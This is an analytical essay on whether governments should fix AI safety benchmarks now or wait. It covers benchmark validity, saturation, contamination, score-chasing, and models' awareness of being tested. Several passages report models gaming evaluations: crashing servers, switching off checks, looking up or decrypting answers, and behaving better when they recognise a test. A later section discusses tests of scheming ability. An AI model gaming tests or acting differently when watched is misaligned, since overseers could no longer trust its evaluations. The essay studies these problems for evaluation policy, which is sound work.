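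Aviation is a good comparison, but it partly undermines the conclusion. The United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, near the start of Apollo's middle stage. The act provided for pilot licenses and aircraft certification decades before safety rules had much statistical support. Inspectors learned from the crashes that followed, and the rules changed many times. If AI followed the same course, governments would regulate early and revise often.

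How mature the science has to be also depends on what a test result is meant to prove. One well-documented break-in is enough to show that a model can break into a network, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every prompt, tool and computing budget that someone else might try. A fixed benchmark could therefore be good enough to trigger extra safeguards well before it was good enough to clear a model as safe. Apollo's objection applies most strongly to using a benchmark to clear models. It also applies to some extent to using one to trigger safeguards, because a developer could dispute a score that came from cheating or from tasks that had little to do with real attacks.

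### Older theories of timing

Engineers and economists were arguing about when to set a standard long before foundation models existed. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped develop the internet, advises writing a standard after the burst of research that follows a discovery but before the wave of investment that comes when companies see a use for it. He pictures the research and the investment as two elephants that crush whoever is standing between them if the gap is narrow. In his view, people understand the subject too poorly before the gap, and after it companies have spent so much on their own approaches that they ignore the standard.

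Clark's argument fits AI in one way, because there is hardly any gap between research and investment. Companies are spending heavily on models while researchers are still working out how to test them, so waiting for a quiet period is unlikely to work. But Clark was thinking of network protocols, which computers need to share to communicate. A company that builds its network on the wrong protocol may have to replace equipment, whereas a developer can run a new test without replacing its model or data centre. A late standard therefore does less harm for tests than for protocols.

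The economic historian Paul David studied the drawbacks of standardizing early in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that typists and manufacturers became locked into the QWERTY keyboard layout because typists' skills had to match their machines, the layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and retraining was expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better layout was weak, so QWERTY may be a poor example of lock-in to an inferior standard. The mechanism David described could still operate elsewhere.

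Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner worked it out formally in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose the value of a test to a laboratory is

value = q + b(n − 1)

where q is the quality of the test, n is the number of laboratories using it, and b is the benefit of being able to compare results with one more laboratory. Ten laboratories use an old test with a quality of 5, a new test has a quality of 8, and b is 1. Each laboratory now gets 5 + 9 = 14. If all ten switched, each would get 8 + 9 = 17, but a laboratory that switched alone would get only 8.

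Farrell and Saloner found that firms don't get stuck on an old standard when they have the same preferences and full information about each other. The first firm switches because it knows the rest will follow. When firms are unsure what the others want, they may all keep the old standard even though they would all prefer the new one. The economists called this excess inertia.

A laboratory can often escape this trap by running both tests, which gives it the better measurement and keeps the comparison. The total is 17 minus the cost of the extra run, so the laboratory gains whenever that cost is below 3. CAISI already runs about ten benchmarks on each model. Its statistical method also lets it replace some of them and keep a common scale, as examination boards do when they write new questions each year. Inertia is therefore a weak argument against fixing a cheap automated test, but a stronger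 one against fixing a laboratory trial that takes months.

When a law requires an official test, a developer's legal duty depends on that test, even if the developer also runs better ones. Lawyers, compliance staff and insurers will have organized their work around the old benchmark, and a company that passes comfortably will see little reason to replace it. But an official body can overcome this inertia by announcing a date for everyone to switch. Whether a fixed benchmark leads to lock-in depends largely on who can change it and how quickly.

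People who want rules now and people who want to wait for better tests can both cite the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms, which is the problem that those who want to wait tend to stress. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive, and those who want rules now tend to stress this later difficulty.

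Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. For AI testing, this favours putting a benchmark in a document that is easy to change over waiting to set one. ISO normally reviews a published standard only after five years, so a benchmark written into one could last long after it had stopped being useful. An agency could instead put the benchmark in a guideline that expired after a year unless it was renewed. If the benchmark turned out to be a bad choice, developers would have done some unnecessary testing. Waiting could allow the release of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

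## Do existing benchmarks measure the risks they are named for?

The simplest argument for waiting to fix a benchmark is that governments should first know what it measures. Judging risk by a safety benchmark requires inferring from the score that the model has some property, such as bias or knowledge of dangerous biology, and then inferring from that property that the model is likely to cause harm. Either inference can be wrong even if the score is correct.

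### Taking a bias benchmark apart

BBQ is a bias benchmark made of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. It can answer "John", "Maria" or "not answerable", and the last is correct because the text doesn't settle the question. Other items supply the missing fact, so the correct answer is a name.

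A model that answers "John" may be following a stereotype, or it may just be a poor reader. In an invented example, two models each answer 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable items. Model A gets all the answerable items and 40 of the unanswerable ones right, and its ten mistakes all follow the stereotype. Model B gets 40 of each kind right, and its ten mistakes on the unanswerable items are split evenly between following the stereotype and going against it. A scores 90 per cent and B scores 80, so A looks less biased, although only A's mistakes lean toward the stereotype.

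BBQ has a separate bias score that would reveal this, but developers more often report accuracy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran 53 models on BBQ and 55 other benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

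Even a perfect BBQ score would be weak evidence about harm. BBQ lets a model answer "not answerable," but a model that ranks job applicants for a company doesn't have that option. The harm also depends on whether anyone checks the ranking before rejecting an applicant.

### From dangerous knowledge to danger

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is closer to the risks that worry governments. It has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked them, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model.

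A WMDP score can understate what a model knows. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 1,000 of the questions, it refused 666, and they counted every refusal as a wrong answer. If the model had answered 85 per cent of the others correctly, it would have scored 28 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Beam's developer instead compared the probabilities that its model gave to the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse. Two evaluators using these different methods could therefore report very different WMDP scores for the same model.

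The score can also overstate knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, showed three models the answer options without the questions. It then set aside the biology items that all three guessed correctly, which left 868. A model could therefore have got almost a third of the items right without knowing any biology. With blind, independent guesses, all three models would have been right on only about 20 items.

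Even a good measure of knowledge would leave out other skills that misuse may require, such as interpreting images and using software tools. In the studies of novices described earlier, models helped much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. Beam's developer accepts that differences in WMDP scores don't directly establish that a model is more or less useful for chemical misuse.

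Adding a refusal test helps, but it makes a single pass mark harder to set. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, refusal and the severity of harmful answers separately. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk from a knowledgeable model that refuses to help, while the refusal rate understates the risk from a model that refuses most requests but gives a usable answer to a few. The severity score covers only the requests a model answered. The three measures are in different units, so they can't be meaningfully added together.

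### How common these problems are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of benchmarks. The reviewers used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored what it was measuring.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of concepts whose meaning is disputed or unclear, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Under official guidance, evaluators should argue in writing that a benchmark is valid, but the original papers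 for nearly half of these benchmarks contain no evidence of validity for them to use.

A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never checked, so these figures don't show that half of all benchmarks are bad. The reviewed papers go up to 2024, and only 8.1 per cent were about alignment, which covers subjects like harmlessness. The reviewers' judgements also varied, with agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) lists the UK AI Security Institute among the institutions that took part, so at least one government tester contributed to the criticism.

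A second review covers safety benchmarks only. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 of them and found that:

- 170 (81 per cent) test only for risks that their creators already knew about and defined in advance
- 166 (79 per cent) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates
- 143 (68 per cent) use single exchanges rather than longer conversations or tasks
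- 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those justify the distinction on principled grounds

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand. The last finding is the most serious for a rule-maker, and a few misclassifications wouldn't change it. On most of these tests, a model loses no more marks for giving one nerve agent recipe than for giving one rude reply.

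### Do safety scores just track general capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, they then measured how closely this score correlated with results on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the capability score and the safety benchmark ranked the models identically.

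Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, had a correlation of 0.82 with models' general capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" scores just by training a larger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. For a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the correlation with capability was –0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was 0.77 on items whose text contains the answer and –0.37 on items whose text doesn't, so an overall accuracy figure may hide two opposite trends.

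Those models are now old, but a newer study by Desai and colleagues found similar problems. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently, while capability benchmarks agreed much more. This gap in agreement was wider for models released since October 2024 (0.38) than for earlier ones (0.21). Two benchmarks were also more likely to agree if they scored answers the same way than if they covered the same subject.

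Tests of agents have some of the same faults. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

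A test meant to measure how well a model behaves has a serious fault if its scores correlate with capability. The correlation is less of a problem in a test of dangerous knowledge, because a model that knows more virology is more capable. But an official would then have to ask what such a test adds to an ordinary science test.

### CAISI's open questions

The American testing centre has published its own list of what it doesn't know. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the centre's blog when it was still CAISI, acknowledge that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Their open questions include:

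- how evaluators can establish construct validity
- how far results apply outside the test
- how well tests before a model's release predict its risks afterwards
- how to judge the quality of an existing benchmark from public information
- how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations

Anyone who sets a pass mark for releasing a model has to assume an answer to the third question. A research office has some reason to stress unsolved problems, since they justify its work, but these problems also limit what the centre can claim for its own reports.

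The European Commission's research service is also cautious about benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 papers that criticize benchmarks and groups their complaints under nine headings. Because it includes only critical papers, it shows the range of problems but not how common each one is.

### From a score to likelihood and severity

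Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a benchmark score measures neither. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the definition from an ISO/IEC guide on product safety and points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems.

Yu and colleagues suggest a partial conversion, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a test by how common such requests are in real use. They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using prevalence figures from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below shows what their formula gives for their data. Their published results for the last two rows don't match the formula.

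| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Answered per million requests of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates are all above 80 per cent, but the estimated exposure varies by a factor of about 800. Violence has the lowest refusal rate, while sexual content has the highest estimated exposure. An official who also considered severity, which the formula leaves out, might worry most about self-harm. The formula also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts.

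Developers mostly avoid this conversion by using capability thresholds. A company promises stronger safeguards once a model can, for instance, give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. It doesn't say how likely an attack would be at that point, or how many deaths it would accept. A risk threshold might be "less than one chance in 10,000 per year that our models contribute to an attack that kills 100 people." The company would have to show that its capability threshold kept the risk below that level.

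In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The reviewers, from the organization SaferAI, judged documents, and the companies may do more in practice than they promise. The reviewers also based their criteria on a framework that one of them had helped to propose. Even so, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could fix much of their governance by copying one another, but none has a good method of risk analysis to copy,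 which suggests that the problem is partly scientific.

For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and held a workshop with 22 experts. They found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, and described developers' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. They considered benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, and of little use for estimating how likely or harmful its use would be.

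One proposed method divides an attack into steps, and experts estimate how much a given benchmark score should raise the chance of success at each step. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds depends heavily on how the steps are related. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If an attacker who can do one step can do them all, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

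This uncertainty also weakens the case for waiting, because a government that waits until someone can convert scores into probabilities of harm may wait many years. In the meantime, a capability threshold could be a reasonable substitute, as long as officials don't mistake it for a measurement of risk.

### Why failure proves less than success

A successful attack is strong evidence that a model has the ability being tested, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators' elicitation was too weak to bring it out. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all new models can carry out a certain attack. The evaluators' setup brings out the ability in 60 per cent of the models that have it, and 2 per cent of the models that lack it appear to succeed by cheating. A model that succeeds then has a 97 per cent chance of having the ability, but a model that fails still has a 29 per cent chance.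 If better elicitation brings out the ability in 95 per cent of the capable models, the chance after a failure drops to 5 per cent, while the chance after a success hardly changes.

A reassuring result is therefore only as good as the elicitation behind it.

A successful jailbreak is stronger evidence about a safeguard than a model's refusals are, because it proves that the safeguard can fail. Even 100 refusals prove only that those 100 attempts didn't work.

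A model can get a good safety score because it is unable to do harmful tasks, not because it refuses them. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, and an agent's safety score falls as it completes more of each task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three agent tests. The score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or was unable to do them. If it was unable, better tools could make it less safe. On R-Judge, the same model recognized only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless.

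### Can a flawed measure still be useful?

Defenders of the current benchmarks can reply that a flawed measure may still rank models correctly. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer reported that its coding model scored 78.1 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, while three comparable open models scored between 83.2 and 86.4 per cent. All four models could guess some of the answers, so the ranking is probably right even if the scores are too high. The ranking supports the limited claim that releasing the model added little dangerous knowledge to what was already available.

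But a ranking can't show that any of the four models is safe. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. If each new model only has to be no more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on the market, a single careless release lowers the standard for every developer.

Some safety tests also have better evidence behind them than the overall figures suggest. In the study by Desai and colleagues, models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, as expected if both kinds of test work. Wang and colleagues found that models with good AgentHarm scores also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, though with only 19 models the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. A committee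 would therefore have better evidence for a test of "compliance with harmful requests" than for a test of "safety". Two good tests of safety may give conflicting results because they cover different parts of it.

Another reply is that people can improve a test's validity only by using it. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark owners keep recalibrating their benchmarks as they learn more. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to do this for uplift studies. Researchers would measure how much a model helps people with a stand-in task and with the real task, repeat this for many pairs of tasks, and check whether the results correlate. The suggested minimum correlation is 0.25, at which the stand-ins would explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in the real results. That might be enough to choose models for further study, but it is a poor basis for a pass mark. For biological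 weapons, researchers can't ethically run the real task, so they would have to check the method on harmless tasks and hope that it also worked for dangerous ones.

This kind of checking needs results from many models on the same tests. Desai and colleagues had to produce their own, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips, and outsiders can't do this for unreleased models. If all developers ran a few common tests and reported the results for each item, researchers could learn much sooner which tests work. Governments could require this without setting a pass mark, and could drop a bias test once the results showed that it mostly measured reasoning.

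## How quickly does a fixed test lose its value?

People who want to delay setting benchmarks also argue that tests become outdated faster than rules can change. Even a benchmark that measures the right thing may stop doing so before a committee finishes writing it into a standard.

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent.

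That last score is on a revised set of problems, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the June 2026 revision has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, which suggests that Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones. In 14 months, models went from solving almost none of the test's problems to solving almost all of them.

A benchmark can lose its value because the best models really have mastered it, because the answers have leaked, because developers or models optimize for the score, or because models detect that they are being tested. These problems often occur together but distort scores in different ways.

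### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

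S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were. The saturated share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The figure for the newer benchmarks matters more to a standards committee, which can easily spend two years on a standard.

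But the "nearly half" figure depends heavily on the researchers' decision to estimate uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, which they did so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 97 per cent and the fifth-best scores 93. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives S = 0.71, so the benchmark counts as saturated. Using all 400 gives S = 0.001, so it still separates the models well. When the researchers reran their analysis with the full count, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category out of five. S can also be high when all the top models do equally badly, which is a different problem.

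Benchmarks with more questions held up better, and so did those written by experts. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but only four were private, which is too few to say much about blind tests.

Cyber tests can saturate even faster. In CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, the highest score on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks from known browser flaws, was 57.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100 per cent. OpenAI may have used a different setup from CAISI's, but a committee that chose ExploitBench in July would have had a saturated test within three months.

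The setup can determine whether a test is saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a standard had fixed the first setup, the test would have seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

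### Contamination

A model can also get a high score because the test items, or close copies, were in its training data. One way to check is to compare its results on items the developer has and hasn't seen. FrontierMath allowed this comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, had 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it didn't have. Contamination would tend to produce the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had, by 52 per cent to 42, but Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

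Keeping test items out of the training data isn't enough if a model can look up the answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and people have posted some of its answers in papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The encryption was meant to prevent leaks, but a capable model that could browse the web and run code could get around it.

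Official cyber tests often use real flaws that have already been published. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model's score fell from 100 to 39 per cent on an exploit benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since the rebuilt tasks may be harder. Still, an official who read only the first score could badly overestimate the model's ability to exploit unpublished flaws.

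A test can stay in official use after people have found this kind of problem. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, increasingly reflected how much of the underlying code a model had seen in training. OpenAI also found that some of the test's automatic checks rejected correct solutions. CAISI was still using the test in July 2026.

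### Chasing the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten weeks before a release. Each week of general work on programming raises both the model's programming ability and its benchmark score by 1 point. Each week of training on tasks that resemble the benchmark raises the score by 3 points but doesn't improve the ability. If customers choose models by their scores, the developer will be tempted to spend all ten weeks on benchmark-like tasks, which would raise the score by 30 points without making the model any better at programming.

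Developers have an incentive to get low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a developer had to add costly safeguards once its model completed more than 60 of 200 break-in tasks, it could train the model to refuse tasks in the official format. The score would fall, but a criminal who worded the request differently would get as much help as before. Goodhart's law is therefore more worrying for a fixed risk test than for an ordinary benchmark, because a misleading score would make a dangerous model look safe.

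Automatic grading makes it easier to train for a test. Because a program can check answers in coding and mathematics, developers have greatly improved models in both through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Progress is harder where success takes judgement. In new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the tests that are easiest to write into a standard may also lose their value fastest.

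Models sometimes pursue higher scores without any help from their developers. In December 2025 CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in its old test records. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. The paper distinguishes "solution contamination", where a model finds the solution somewhere it shouldn't be available, from "grader gaming", where a model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

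| Test | What the models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

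Most of these rates are too low to matter much. But on a 200-task test, 4.8 per cent is almost ten tasks, enough to raise a model's score from 55 to above a pass mark of 60. Low rates are also hard to detect by hand. If a model cheats in 0.3 per cent of runs, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search the transcripts.

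CAISI's figures are lower bounds for models that are more than a year old. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. This proves only that the loopholes exist, but a capable model can also look for them.

### Models that recognize a test

The available figures suggest that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is becoming more common. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it did so in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema rightly criticizes Anthropic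 for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found something similar in Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), though the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the methods differ. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the level of American ones in a few months.

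Evidence on how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. Adding one line that told it the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Under a rule that set the limit at 20 per cent, Fable 5.2 would have passed only with the added line.

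OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one shifted the results in opposite directions, and the gap was largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests, so an outside group should repeat this study.

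The two findings may be compatible, since the line added in the Fable experiment included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark. If so, testers can't correct for awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, because the effect depends on what the model infers the testers want. This would be easier to infer for a benchmark named in a law than for most others, because its purpose would be public and later models would probably train on articles about it. Even if the test were blind, with its items hidden, its purpose would be hard to hide.

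### Ten doublings in 36 months

The most dramatic version of the argument compares the pace of AI with the pace of standards. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), estimates that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

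If a committee took 36 months to write a standard and the trend continued, the horizon would double 36 / 3.6 = 10 times. It would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or around 14 years of full-time work.

Thirty-six months is a realistic length for a standards project. ISO (2020) offers committees a 36-month track, but some projects overrun. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records a project that moved from 24 to 36 months because its leader thought 24 was too short, even though the project only revised an existing standard. An old ISO document gives an average of 3.6 years for standards published in 2002, when ISO was trying to speed up its process. At METR's current rate, that would be 12 doublings.

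But a committee can wait to choose its test. On the 36-month track, the draft that national members vote on is due after 24 months. If the committee chose the test then, the test would be about a year old at publication, and the horizon would have grown about tenfold. The delay after publication may matter more, because ISO usually waits five years before reviewing a standard.

The thousandfold figure is also sensitive to the doubling time. A doubling time 10 per cent shorter would give a factor of about 2,200, and one 10 per cent longer would give about 550. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent, though a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026). Changing the tasks has a bigger effect. METR's estimate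 of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it updated its task set in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Over three years, that difference would compound to nearly a factor of five.

METR's own test has also lost value. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In March 2026, the best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since added longer tasks, but it can't feasibly time people on tasks that take many years.

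Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rose more steadily with length for longer tasks, but the data can't show whether that continues for tasks that take months.

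Real work may also be harder than METR's tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside two companies, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. But progress could speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an earlier METR report, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

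But an increase much smaller than a thousandfold would still support the case for waiting. Suppose the committee chooses a fixed test whose tasks are all about the same length, and the best model scores 50 per cent on it at the time. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the link between task length and success, and the score's rise depends on how steep that curve is. This table assumes that the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. The table's slower rate is close to the long-run trend from 2019 to 2025.

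| Months after choosing the test | Score if horizons double every 3.6 months | Score if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 88% | 74% |
| 18 | 95% | 82% |
| 36 | 99.7% | 96% |

Even at half the current pace, the horizon would grow 35-fold in three years, and the test would be nearly saturated by the time the standard came out. The committee could delay saturation somewhat by starting with harder tasks or a wider range of them, but FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted only 14 months, even though scores on it started at about 5 per cent.

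### What a perfect score still proves

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that a saturated test is still informative. A model that passes every item of a dangerous-capability test has shown the capability, provided that it didn't cheat. If a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 60 of 200 tasks, and the five best models all complete 199, they all need the safeguards even though the test can't rank them.

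This is a strong reply for a rule that only has to detect a capability. Akhtar and colleagues also accept that saturation of a valid test can be good news, because models may have mastered the task. But the committee still has to decide which capability the test has detected. Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench is good evidence that it can build attacks from known browser flaws, which endangers anyone who is slow to install updates. Its 39 per cent on the rebuilt test is better evidence of how well it can exploit unpublished flaws. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the model would need extra safeguards under the first test but not under the second.

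Saturation also removes a reason to think a model is safe. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, tests for two abilities that a model would need in order to scheme against its developer. A model that fails the tests very likely can't scheme successfully, so its developer can argue that it is safe in this respect. Once models pass, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to show that the model won't use the abilities or that safeguards would stop it. A harder test of the same skills might show how much worse the problem had become, but it wouldn't let the developer argue again that the model is unable to scheme.

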